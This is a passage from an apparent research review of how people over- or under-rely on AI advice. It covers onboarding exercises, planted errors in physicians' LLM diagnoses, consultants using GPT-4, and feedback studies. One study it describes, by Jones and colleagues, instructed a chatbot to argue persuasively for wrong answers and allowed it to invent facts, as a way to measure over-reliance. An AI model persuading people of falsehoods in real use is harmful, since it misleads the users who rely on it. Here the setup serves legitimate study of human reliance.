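If a flawless start makes people trust an AI too much, a bad start might make them trust it too little. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) cite earlier work by Nourani and colleagues and by Tolmeijer and colleagues suggesting that people who see an AI fail early underestimate it and rely on it less. They tested whether the order of successes and failures mattered in their own training exercise, which they called debugging.

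The task was again to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The AI was a version of BERT, and it highlighted the ten words that had influenced it most. The 234 crowd workers first judged ten reviews, answering alone and then again with the AI's advice. Most then did the debugging exercise, which consisted of eight further reviews with the AI's verdict and highlights already on screen. They corrected any highlight that seemed wrong and marked whether they thought the verdict was right. The screen then showed whether it was, and which highlights they should have changed. Afterwards they judged another ten reviews in the ordinary way. A control group of 57 got the same eight reviews as ordinary cases, with no feedback. (People had already worked with the AI before the exercise, so this isn't onboarding in the strict sense.)

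The AI was right about 80% of the reviews in each ordinary set but only half of those in the exercise. He and colleagues chose the lower figure to encourage participants to be critical and to avoid revealing the AI's real accuracy. Sixty participants saw the AI's right verdicts first, 58 saw its wrong verdicts first, and 59 saw them in random order.

After the exercise, people relied on the AI less, but not more appropriately. Relative AI reliance, which measures how often people switched from a wrong first answer to right advice, fell from 38% to 30%. Relative self-reliance went from 64% to 61%, though it should have risen if people had simply become more cautious. Final accuracy fell from 67% to 63%, which was significant in one of the tests.

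People who saw the wrong verdicts first had the largest reported drop in relative AI reliance, from 43% to 29%, though a follow-up test did not confirm it. In the group that saw right verdicts first, 14 people went on to match or beat the AI's accuracy without accepting all of its advice, compared with nine in each of the other two debugging groups and 11 in the control group. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, so the order of the verdicts may not have caused them.

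He and colleagues suggest that early exposure to the AI's weaknesses left a bad impression, and that people who overrated their own ability were especially quick to dismiss it. They also consider that the exercise may have made the highlighted words seem less plausible. The data support the first explanation only weakly. Participants already had a low opinion of the AI before the exercise. On average, they estimated that it had judged 5.8 of the first ten reviews correctly, when the true figure was eight, and their average estimate for the last ten was also 5.8. Tiredness may have contributed to the fall in accuracy, since the study took 51 minutes on average instead of the planned 30. The comparison of all the groups found no significant difference in how reliance changed, but that doesn't rule out an effect of tiredness.

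The exercise also gave people little that they could use later. Participants who doubted a verdict on a hotel review could only reread the review, whereas trainees in the simulator could look up the readings and find out what was wrong.

### Correcting users' view of their own skill

When a user's answer conflicts with the AI's, she has to decide which is more likely to be right, and that depends on her own accuracy as much as the AI's. Suppose an AI answers 67% of questions correctly, and a user knows this but believes that she answers 80% correctly. She will tend to keep her own answers. If she actually answers only 45% correctly, she will get many questions wrong that the AI got right, even though she knew how accurate the AI was. *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (He, 2025), a dissertation that draws together several of these experiments, links misjudging the AI's competence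 to over-reliance and misjudging one's own to under-reliance.

He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, tried to correct such misjudgements with a tutorial. Their 249 crowd workers answered multiple-choice logical reasoning questions, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right about four questions in six. After the first six questions, they estimated how many they had got right. Half then took the tutorial, which had four more questions. After each one, they saw the right answer and, if theirs was wrong, a written explanation of why the right answer was better. The AI was wrong about two of the four, so people saw its mistakes as well as their own. The other half answered the same four questions without feedback. Everyone then answered a final six questions.

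In the first set, 101 people overestimated their score. They switched to the AI's answer 32% of the time when it differed from their own, compared with 53% for people whose estimates were accurate. This fits the idea that overconfidence causes under-reliance, but part of the link comes from how overconfidence was measured. Someone who rejects correct advice gets more questions wrong, so her estimate is more likely to be too high.

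He et al. then looked at the people who had misjudged their score and taken the tutorial. Their estimates were off by an average of 1.67 questions before the tutorial and 1.14 after it (p < 0.001). How their reliance changed depended on whether they had first overestimated or underestimated their score.

| | 37 people who had underestimated themselves, before and after | 50 people who had overestimated themselves, before and after |
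|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 73%, then 55% | 46%, then 51% |
| Relative AI reliance | 68%, then 45% | 24%, then 36% |
| Relative self-reliance | 72%, then 30% | 29%, then 52% |

The declines among underestimators were significant, but the gains among overestimators did not meet the strict significance threshold the researchers had set to allow for several tests. He and colleagues suggest that underestimators became overconfident after learning that they were better than they had thought and seeing the AI make mistakes. They recommend that tutorials show the strengths and weaknesses of both the user and the AI.

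Chance could have produced much of this pattern without the tutorial. A score on six questions depends heavily on luck. People who were lucky in the first set were more likely to beat their own estimate and so count as underestimators, but their luck would not have carried over to the next set. Unlucky people were more likely to count as overestimators, and could expect to do better next time. Both groups' scores did move towards the average for all participants, 57%. Chance could also have produced much of the improvement in self-estimates, because the analysis left out everyone whose first estimate had been accurate. He and colleagues ran these comparisons only on people who had taken the tutorial. Running them on the people who hadn't would have shown how much of the change was due to chance.

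Comparing everyone who took the tutorial with everyone who didn't is fairer, because participants were assigned at random. In the final set, these two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or in any measure of reliance. He and colleagues believe that the benefit to overestimators and the harm to underestimators cancelled out. Alternatively, four questions with feedback may have had little effect on anyone.

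### How many errors, of which kind and in what order

The best-supported advice is that practice should include every kind of error that matters in the job, because people who had seen an aid miss faults were no better prepared for a wrong diagnosis. An AI that reads scans can mark harmless tissue or fail to mark a cancer, and practice on false marks may not prepare readers for missed cancers. Sánchez describes a small eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers worked with and without AI. On cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) was 71% without AI and 39% with it.

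None of these experiments varied the number of errors while keeping everything else the same. In the simulators, one early wrong diagnosis or two missed faults out of ten were enough to change behaviour. After four errors in eight hotel reviews, participants relied on the AI less and their judgement was no better, but the different task could explain this as easily as the larger number of errors.

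Practice cases drawn at random may contain no errors, as in the hotel-review tutorials. If the AI is right 95% of the time, a practice set needs 45 cases to have a 90% chance of including at least one error. Adding errors on purpose solves this but makes the AI look worse than it is. The obvious remedy is to tell users that the practice set contains more errors than usual and to give them the AI's real accuracy. This would be easy to test, but participants in the debugging experiment, where it might have mattered most, were deliberately not told the real accuracy.

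The evidence on when to show users the AI's errors is weak and seems to conflict. An early error helped in the simulator, but in the debugging exercise, people who saw the AI's wrong verdicts first appeared to do worse, if order made any difference. The two groups started out very differently, though. Simulator users were able to check diagnoses but tended to accept them without checking enough, while the hotel-review participants already underrated the AI and had no good way to verify its verdicts. An early error probably helps people who would otherwise accept too much, and it may harm people who already reject too much. A trainer could have new users judge a few cases with the AI to see which tendency they have before choosing what to show them.

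## Trials in medicine, consulting and child-welfare screening

Professionals may rely on AI differently from the crowd workers and students in most onboarding experiments. They can often check advice against their own expertise, which people judging hotel reviews could not do. But they work under time pressure, and experience with a good tool can give them reason to stop checking. A few trials have tested professionals, or people training for a profession, on cases where the AI's advice was wrong.

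### Physicians after a 20-hour course

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint, reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi's group at Lahore University of Management Sciences in Pakistan ran the trial from June to August 2025, and a journal has since published it. The course taught physicians what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. The trial's entry rules, reproduced in FindATrial's *Measuring automation bias in doctors using AI for diagnosis*, required only ten hours of training, but also hands-on practice. Both figures are far longer than the few minutes that most AI literacy lessons for the public take.

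Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients from written case descriptions. For each patient, they could consult or ignore a diagnostic recommendation from GPT-4o, and they could also use conventional reference sources. The researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into three of the six recommendations shown to 22 randomly chosen physicians. The other 22 saw GPT-4o's original recommendations.

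Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the participating physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, for findings that supported or opposed each one, for their top diagnosis and for sensible next steps. The score therefore measures the quality of their reasoning, and a participant who followed a wrong recommendation could still earn some points.

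| | Recommendations without planted errors | Errors in three of six recommendations | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Score for the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because the physicians in the error group got sound advice on half of their cases. If they did as well as the other group on those, the whole unadjusted gap of 11.6 points came from the other three cases, where they must have scored about 23 points lower. *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial, also reports that roughly 70% of physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT. The errors can't have misled the rest, so the loss among those who did consult it would be about 33 points on each affected case.

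### How much of the drop was automation bias

Every physician in the trial had taken the course, so the result is evidence that automation bias persists after training. Without an untrained group for comparison, the trial can't show how much training reduces the bias, if at all.

The size of the bias is also uncertain, because the trial compared wrong advice with right advice and had no group without AI. Suppose a physician would score 70% on a hard case alone and 85% with right advice. If she gets wrong advice but recognises and ignores it, she still scores 70%, which is 15 points lower than with right advice, even though she relied on the AI perfectly. Part of the 14-point drop could therefore reflect the missing benefit of right advice. This is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because in an experiment with management consultants, those who had a misleading AI did worse than those who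 had none.

Half of the advice in the error group was wrong, probably far more than these physicians had reason to expect. As in the mammography study, the test may have penalised light checking that would be sensible with the real tool.

The form of the advice could also matter, since a wrong mammogram rating is a single category, whereas a language model produces several sentences of fluent argument. Sánchez raises the concern that such language conveys more confidence than the answer deserves and so makes automation bias more likely, but adds that none of the studies in the review tested this directly. The Lahore trial couldn't test it either, because everyone who consulted the AI read advice in the same style.

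### A warning light beside each recommendation

For its next trial, the group kept the training and added help during use. In the preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested 72 physicians trained to use AI on six vignettes with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations again contained planted errors. The control group could consult the recommendations as plain text. The other group also saw a nudge, a small change in presentation that steers people without restricting their choices.

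The nudge had two parts. The top of the panel showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test sets, to remind physicians that it makes mistakes. Each recommendation also came with a confidence rating and a coloured light. Three language models from different companies (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) would each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the average would determine the colour, according to the plan that Lahore University of Management Sciences registered under the same title.

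| Light | Average confidence of the three models |
|---|---|
| Red | Below ChatGPT's usual accuracy |
| Orange | Above its usual accuracy but below 100% |
| Green | 100% |

In a hypothetical example, suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 85%. If the three models rate a recommendation's chance of being right at 60%, 75% and 66%, the average is 67% and the light is red. If they rate it at 98%, 95% and 92%, the average is 95%, but the light is still orange because green requires 100% from all three. Under these rules, a physician could often see an orange light, a milder warning than red, beside good advice.

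Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without it (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, p = 0.016). This doesn't establish that the nudge would help with a more accurate AI, because the figure averages cases with right and wrong advice. If the nudge changed nothing where the advice was right, it raised scores by about 15 points where the advice was wrong, and physicians became clearly better at telling right advice from wrong. But a gain of 20 points on wrong advice and a loss of five on right advice would give almost the same average, and the nudge would then lower scores with any AI that was right more than 80% of the time.

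The trial also tested both parts of the nudge, the accuracy figure and the light, together. The light is the more likely source of any gain in discrimination because only it varied from case to case. Onboarding material could include the accuracy figure, but the light has to appear with each case.

Planted errors probably made the light look more reliable than it would be in a hospital. One of the three models in the plan was GPT-5.1, which had also supplied the advice. When it rates a recommendation, it has a good chance of detecting an error that researchers planted. It is less likely to detect its own mistakes, which models trained on similar material may share. A test with ChatGPT's natural errors would show whether the light still turns red when it should.

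### Medical students after a lecture

Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, piloted a much shorter lesson with 185 second-year medical students who had not yet begun clinical placements. The students heard an introductory lecture on what AI can and can't do. They then worked through a case in a web application, ranked the possible diagnoses, consulted an AI chatbot and ranked the diagnoses again. They also rated how much the AI had influenced their reasoning.

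Accuracy rose overall (p < 0.001). It improved for 65 students, fell for 26 and stayed the same for the other 94. The students who had done worst before consulting the AI gained most, but they also had the most room to improve, and some had probably just been unlucky with their first ranking.

Twenty-six students did worse, which suggests that a lecture on AI's limits doesn't prevent harmful changes of mind. That number would be alarming if only 30 students got misleading advice, but if 150 did, most of them resisted it.

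Students whose accuracy changed, for better or worse, rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same. Hayden and colleagues conclude that students did not appear to reliably distinguish helpful from harmful influence. The ratings are weak evidence for this, because a student who reordered her list after talking to the chatbot would naturally call it influential whether or not she thought the new list was better. Asking students how confident they were in each change would be more informative.

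The pilot compared students only with their own earlier answers, so it can't separate the effect of the lecture from that of the chatbot or of thinking about the case a second time. Hayden and colleagues recommend combining such lectures with practice cases and a teacher-led discussion. That is reasonable, especially for the 26 students who could learn from the discussion which suggestion had misled them, but the pilot didn't compare this combination with anything else.

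### The missing untrained group

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned doctors to an AI-literacy course or no course and then measured how much right and wrong advice each group accepted, so the case for training rests on indirect comparisons. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites an earlier trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, and more recent work suggesting that the benefits may be stronger when doctors also receive AI-literacy training. But trials can also differ in their physicians, cases and AI models, and any of these differences could explain why one found a larger benefit than another.

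The evidence has similar gaps outside medicine. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, observe that the evidence for training educators in AI comes largely from self-report, knowledge tests and interviews. To study behaviour instead, they gave 87 university educators an online course on AI's abilities and limits, prompting and the evaluation of output. They then analysed 214 chatbots that the educators had built and more than 17,000 messages that the educators, their colleagues and later users had exchanged with the chatbots. These records are better evidence of behaviour than questionnaires, but they can't show what the educators would have done without the course, because all of them had taken it.

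A trial with an untrained group would be practical, because researchers could test half of the physicians before the course and half after it, and everyone would still be trained. But it would need to be larger than those in Lahore. Judging by the confidence interval in the nudge trial, a trial of similar design would need about 230 physicians to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point effect on diagnostic scores.

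### Consultants who learned to write prompts

A randomised experiment in management consulting compared people who received training with people who used the same AI without it. Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran the experiment in 2023 with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. *Organization Science* published the final version of the paper in March 2026, and Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) summarises the results. Consultants worked without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after an overview of prompt engineering, which means writing instructions that get good output from a language model. The overview used videos and documents to explain and illustrate effective ways to use GPT-4.

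About half of the consultants developed a new shoe for a neglected market, from first ideas to a press release. GPT-4 was good at this kind of work. The others used a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with insiders to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed how a careful reader would interpret the numbers. The researchers had designed this case so that GPT-4, given the instructions and all the material, would reach the wrong conclusion.

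| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand case, correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Brand case, average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Brand case, coherence of the argument (out of 10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| Shoe project, quality (out of 10) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |

On the brand case, consultants with the overview scored about 11 points worse than those who had GPT-4 alone. The difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.08). The group sizes imply a 95% confidence interval from about 22 points worse to about one point better, so the overview may have done serious harm or practically none. A sizeable benefit is unlikely. The evidence that GPT-4 itself did harm is much stronger, since both groups with it did significantly worse than the group without it.

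Harvard Business School attributes the failures to over-reliance, saying that consultants trusted the AI's analysis and followed it to the wrong answer. This is probably true of many of them, but the percentages aren't rates of over-reliance, because 15.5% of consultants chose the wrong brand even without AI, and some of those with GPT-4 would have made the same mistake unaided. Compared with having no AI, access to GPT-4 alone raised the share of wrong answers by about 14 percentage points, and access with the overview raised it by about 24.

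### Why lessons in use might increase over-reliance

One possible reason is that people who learn to use an AI well hand more of the work to it. Consultants with the overview finished the brand case almost five minutes sooner than those with GPT-4 alone (p = 0.02), which left less time for the interviews that contained the crucial details. They may have checked the AI's work less, but with practice they may also have needed fewer attempts to get a usable draft. The overview did not significantly change how long people took on the shoe project, where the AI was reliable.

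Better prompts could also produce more persuasive mistakes. Graders who had not been told the right answer judged the overview group's arguments slightly more coherent than those of the group with GPT-4 alone, though this difference was also borderline (p = 0.10). A consultant may take a well-organised recommendation as a sign that the underlying analysis is sound. The AI's error lay in what it had overlooked, so the prose would not have alerted her to it.

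The overview may also have worked as an endorsement. People whose employer provides a tool and teaches them how to get the most from it may reasonably infer that it suits the task they are about to do. Material that illustrates effective use also tends to show the tool succeeding, so it could create the same misleading impression as a practice set without errors. The experiment didn't isolate any of these explanations, and part of the 11-point difference may be due to chance.

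Taken with the shoe project, the result looks like a general increase in reliance on the AI, whereas warnings reduce reliance. The overview slightly improved the quality of the shoe proposals (5.86 compared with 5.68, p = 0.01), where following the AI was a good idea, and probably made recommendations worse where it was a bad idea. Whether a firm gains from such training depends on how much of its work falls into each category and how costly the mistakes are, since a somewhat better press release may not make up for advising a client to invest in the wrong brand.

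Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the boundary between the two kinds of task a "jagged technological frontier", because tasks that seem equally hard to a person can fall on either side of it. They tested only one task beyond it, with a model from spring 2023, and newer models may well solve that task. But each new release moves the frontier, so users still need some way to find out where it lies.

The physicians' course in Lahore taught both prompting and critical evaluation. If prompting lessons encourage people to rely on AI and evaluation lessons make them check it, the two effects could partly cancel out, and a test of the whole course would miss both. Teaching the two parts to separate groups would show whether they have opposing effects. For the consultants, a worked case in which GPT-4 gave a polished wrong answer and the interviews revealed why it was wrong would have been an obvious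 addition to the overview.

### Critical use in child-welfare screening

Each of these tests had an answer key, but much professional work doesn't. Child-welfare screeners decide which reports of suspected abuse or neglect need an investigation, and some use a statistical model's prediction to help them. Suppose a model predicts that a child is unlikely to enter foster care within two years, and two years later the child is still at home, so the prediction was right. But the original call described the child alone in a flat that night. A screener who sent someone to check made a good decision, because she had to judge the child's immediate safety, which the model didn't predict. The grid of four outcomes would still count her decision as under-reliance, since she rejected correct advice.

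In *Training Towards Critical Use* (2023), Kawakami and colleagues propose evaluating this kind of work by how people reach a decision rather than by whether the decision matches a recorded outcome. Their standard is critical use, the ability to weigh an AI's prediction against knowledge that the user has and the model doesn't. A screener would ask what information the model could have used, look for other relevant facts, and consider whether those facts should change her decision.

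Those facts can give a screener reason to doubt either a low or a high prediction. In a hypothetical case, a model gives a family a low risk because it has no record of them, but the caller explains that they moved to the area last month. The missing record is then weak evidence that the child is safe. In another, the model gives a high risk because of many earlier reports, but the caller's account shows that they all concern a single incident that investigators have already resolved. In both cases, the screener has a specific reason to depart from the prediction, rather than a general suspicion of AI.

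Kawakami and colleagues tested training for critical use in a randomised online experiment on child-maltreatment screening. Novices practised making decisions with an AI's predictions, at a faster pace than real work allows and with nothing at stake. With practice, they came to disagree with the AI in patterns that resembled those of experienced workers. Their explanations of their decisions suggest that they learned when to rely on the predictions by drawing on the written case narratives, which the model had no access to.

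Deciding like experienced workers is a sensible goal for novices when nobody can be certain which decisions were right, but it doesn't prove good judgement. If experienced screeners are too suspicious of some families or too easily reassured by others, novices who learn to decide like them will make the same mistakes. A screener may also give too much weight to a vivid but uninformative narrative and override predictions she should have accepted. People's explanations of their decisions help to check for this, though they may include reasons people thought of only after deciding.

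Training in critical use is easier to keep up to date than lessons about error regions, because developers already know what information a model receives. A sentence such as "the model does not receive the caller's account" is easy to put in an introduction and stays true until the inputs change. It also gives screeners a reason to check the caller's account for grounds to disagree with the model.

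Knowing what a model can't see would have been less useful to the physicians and consultants, who had to catch errors by reasoning better than the AI from the same material. The vignettes gave the physicians no information about the patient that ChatGPT lacked, and in the consultants' task GPT-4 had the interview notes but misread them.

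## Feedback during use compared with training before use

An introduction can contain only what its writers knew when they wrote it. Users who find out after each decision whether the AI was right can learn how well it performs on their own mix of cases, and whether they do better than it does. But they learn only from the errors that happen to come up, and an error may do harm before they learn from it. A prepared lesson can show users a rare error before they make real decisions.

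Feedback can also reduce the effect of introductory information. Yin and colleagues found that a feedback screen weakened the influence of a stated accuracy figure.

### Learning an error region by trial and error

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) built a game to study how people learn from feedback alone where an AI fails. Crowd workers watched objects pass along an assembly line while an AI called Marvin judged whether each one was defective. They could accept Marvin's answer or press a button that worked out the right one. Skill at spotting defects did not help, because the game generated the rule for defects at random. Workers could score well only by learning when Marvin made mistakes.

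Players earned 4 cents for accepting a right answer from the AI, Marvin, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and earned nothing for pressing the button instead. Accepting therefore made money on average only when Marvin's chance of being right was above 80%. In one version, Marvin failed on every small circle. One player first learned to reject small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and worked out that colour didn't matter only after several more mistakes. She made most of her wrong decisions before about the 45th object, although Marvin's failures followed the simplest kind of two-feature rule and the feedback was immediate.

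On average, players moved closer to perfect play as the game went on. They earned more when one description, such as red squares, covered all of Marvin's errors than when it took two, such as red squares and small circles. They generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, since each feature was another possible explanation for a mistake.

The error region was also harder to learn when Marvin failed less consistently. In some versions, Marvin failed on 100%, 85% or 70% of the objects in the region and never outside it, and players' choices improved over time in all of these. In another version, Marvin failed on 85% of the objects inside the region and 15% of those outside it, and the share of players who made the best choice stayed close to 50%.

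The payments may explain part of that result. Outside the region, accepting an answer from this last Marvin earned an average of 1 cent, compared with 4 cents from a Marvin that made no errors there, so players had less reason to work out when it was safe to accept. Bansal and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to filter out spam. Some of those workers had probably tried to learn the region and failed, so the results may make learning look easier than it is.

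Real AI systems tend to resemble the last version of Marvin, making many errors in some kinds of cases and a few everywhere else. Even attentive users are likely to learn slowly from feedback alone with such systems.

People who do learn an error region may be able to do more than reject advice. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a combat game in which researchers had made an AI fail under particular conditions, such as an enemy in the bottom left of the map combined with an odd number of marines on the player's side. Players who understood the conditions chose better when to use the AI, and could also prevent a failure by luring enemies out of that corner. (This AI acted for the players instead of advising them. The players who understood it may also have been better at the game in other ways.)

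### How often feedback misses a rare error

In a hypothetical example, one kind of case makes up 5% of a user's workload, and the AI errs in 60% of those cases. These errors therefore occur in 3% of all cases, and a user who gets feedback on n cases has a 0.97^n chance of seeing none of them.

| | Feedback on every case | Feedback on one case in five |
|---|---|---|
| Users who have seen no such error after 50 cases | 22% | 74% |
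| Users who have seen two or more after 50 cases | 44% | 3% |
| Cases needed for a 90% chance of seeing at least one | 76 | 380 |

Users rarely learn where an AI fails from seeing one error. The player who struggled with small circles needed several mistakes to find a pattern in two features, and a loan application or a scan has many more features. A prepared lesson can show half a dozen similar errors in a few minutes and describe what they have in common.

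The benefit of such a lesson may still be small. In a yes/no task, a user who rejected all the AI's advice in this region would be right 60% of the time there instead of 40%. Because the region is only 5% of the workload, her overall accuracy would rise by one percentage point. That gain may be well worth a few minutes of training if it prevents missed cancers, but less so if it prevents misfiled emails.

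### Feedback on an AI's track record

Users might learn from feedback whether an AI is dependable in general, even if they don't learn any pattern. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with psychology students and GPT-4.5. The students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics and probability, then discussed five of them with the chatbot and could change their answers.

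The researchers told the chatbot which answer to argue for. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer. All the students had read a short general warning that the adviser might not always be correct and that they should think critically.

The 123 students in the first experiment learned the right answer after each conversation, while the 128 in the second did not. The fifth question was one the student had been unsure about.

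| Chatbot's record on the first four questions | Changed to its answer on the fifth, with feedback | Changed to its answer on the fifth, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

These two experiments took place at different times, so Jones and colleagues ran a third and randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. The fifth question was now one that the student had answered correctly and with high confidence (95% on average), and the chatbot always argued for the wrong answer, so every change of mind was over-reliance. Among students who had feedback and talked with the chatbot, 67% changed to the wrong answer when the chatbot had a good record and 21% when it had a bad one. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which did not differ significantly. The warning to think critically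 was not enough to make students notice that the chatbot was always wrong.

Feedback also seems to have increased overreliance when the chatbot had a good record. Students who knew that the chatbot had been right four times were more likely to accept a wrong answer from it than students who had received the same four right answers without confirmation (67% compared with 38%). With at least 39 students in each group, a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

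Feedback shifted students' overall reliance on the chatbot in these experiments. In the first, where the chatbot's last answer was right for about half of the students, it persuaded them about as often when it was wrong (82%) as when it was right (76%). But students couldn't reasonably have learned to be more selective, because the chatbot's errors didn't depend on the topic or the type of question.

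The chatbot was told to be as persuasive as possible and was allowed to make things up, so an ordinary assistant would probably mislead fewer people. In the third experiment, some students saw only a one-line hint with the AI's answer, and far fewer of them changed their minds. With feedback, 25% did so after a good record and 6% after a bad one, compared with 19% and 16% without feedback.

### Judging an AI by whether it agrees

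Users who can't see outcomes may fall back on their own opinions. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) ran three experiments to test whether people trust a model more when it agrees with them. Crowd workers predicted the outcomes of speed dates with a model's help. For each of the first 20 cases, most people in a pilot study had confidently given the same answer. The model agreed with that answer in 40%, 70% or 100% of these cases, depending on the group. Workers received no feedback, and the researchers then measured how willing they were to follow the model on ten more cases.

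In Lu and Yin's experiment, workers relied more on a model that had agreed with them more often. This is sensible when people's confident answers are usually right, but some popular answers in this experiment were wrong. Suppose a user is right 70% of the time on yes/no questions. An AI that is right 80% of the time, with errors unrelated to hers, will agree with her in only 62% of cases. An AI that copies her habits exactly will agree every time, so she would judge it the better model even though it never corrects her mistakes. Lu and Yin warn that people may over-rely on models that share their biases and under-rely on models whose strengths complement their own.

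In the second experiment, workers learned the model's overall accuracy on the first 20 cases, which was either 50% or 80%. How much they relied on the model then depended mostly on that figure rather than on how often the model had agreed with them earlier. An organisation that can't give feedback on every case could therefore still tell users from time to time how the AI has performed, so that they have a better guide than agreement, which can mislead them.

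Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022), in *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, found that agreement between worker and algorithm had much less influence. Their analysis covers 493 crowd workers who predicted whether criminal defendants would be rearrested. In the first 15 cases, the researchers switched between two equally accurate models so that the advice matched the worker's own prediction on nine, five or one of the ten hardest. About half of the workers also learned each defendant's actual outcome. In the next 15 cases, nobody received feedback, and earlier agreement had little effect on how often workers followed the algorithm. Agreement made workers more confident in their predictions only if they had received no feedback.

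The two findings are compatible if people hold disagreement against an AI only when they are sure of their own answer. Lu and Yin varied agreement on cases that people felt sure about, while Fogliato and colleagues varied it on hard ones. Workers in the rearrest study had also read that the algorithm's probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that events it rated 70% likely happened about 70% of the time. That introduction may have reduced their need to judge the algorithm by whether it agreed with them, although the study didn't test this.

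### Late and one-sided outcomes

In many jobs, outcomes arrive too late for users to learn much from them. Lu and Yin give college admissions, long-term investment and matchmaking as examples. By the time an admissions officer finds out how a student did, the officer may have forgotten why they followed the AI's advice, and the college may be using a different model. Outcomes can also have several causes. Jones and colleagues point out that a job application or business decision may fail for reasons unrelated to the AI's advice.

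Sometimes a decision determines whether anyone sees the outcome. Suppose an AI advises a bank on 100 loan applicants. It recommends approving 60, of whom 54 would repay, and rejecting 40, of whom 12 would repay. The AI is right in 82 cases. A loan officer who follows all of its advice sees the outcomes of only the 60 approved loans, six of which go bad, so the AI appears to be right 90% of the time. She never sees its more common mistake, rejecting people who would have repaid. If she learns anything from the six bad loans, it will probably be to approve fewer applicants.

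A prepared lesson could correct this, but more feedback of the same kind won't. Before the bank had the AI, it probably approved some applicants whom the AI would have rejected, and it knows whether they repaid. A trainer could run the old applications through the AI and show loan officers which applicants it would have rejected even though they repaid.

### Trust gained from success and lost after errors

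Feedback can make people too wary of an AI that is better than the alternative. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people who had seen an algorithm make forecasts, including mistaken ones, were less likely to choose it over a human forecaster, even if they had seen it outperform the human. This reluctance is now usually called "algorithm aversion".

Excessive trust seems to be the more common problem with language models. In Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, students followed advice from GPT-4.5 more often than advice from humans (83% compared with 65%). A good track record also increased the chatbot's influence more than the human advisers' influence. In the first experiment, students' willingness to change to the chatbot's answer started high. It fell when feedback revealed errors, but rose from 80% to 95% within four conversations when the chatbot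 was always right.

In work published in 2023 and 2024, Kahr and colleagues asked people to estimate prison sentences for 20 criminal cases with advice from an AI. People relied more on an accurate AI than on an inaccurate one, and their reliance did not decline over the 20 cases. Reported trust in the accurate AI increased.

Growing trust in an accurate AI is reasonable, but it can make the AI's errors harder to catch. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) had doctors diagnose 30 patients from lists of symptoms with help from a simulated AI that was right 71% of the time. After each case, the doctors learned the correct diagnosis and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. When the AI disagreed with their first answer, doctors accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. In the same cases, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses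 if their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

These doctors received complete and immediate feedback, but their reliance still rose and fell with their trust. Some of this movement may have come from luck. An AI that is right 71% of the time will get five cases in a row right about 18% of the time, and a doctor who has just seen such a run may overestimate the AI. The researchers did not assign levels of trust, so doctors who trusted the AI highly may also have differed in knowledge or caution.

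The evidence that over-reliance grows with use comes from sessions of at most a few dozen decisions, and none of the experiments covered here followed users for months.

### Learning the task while using the AI

Users who become better at the task itself can catch an AI's errors without knowing anything about the AI. Schemmer, Bartos and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, studied this with 100 participants, who had to tell four species of black bird apart in photographs. After a short tutorial, participants took a test of eight pictures without AI. They then classified 16 birds, answering each time on their own before seeing the AI's advice, which was wrong half the time. Finally, they took another test without AI.

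Participants received no outcome feedback on the 16 birds, but half of them saw example photographs with each piece of advice. Some photographs showed the species the AI had chosen, and others showed the most similar birds of another species. The examples had verified labels, so people could learn from them even when the AI was wrong.

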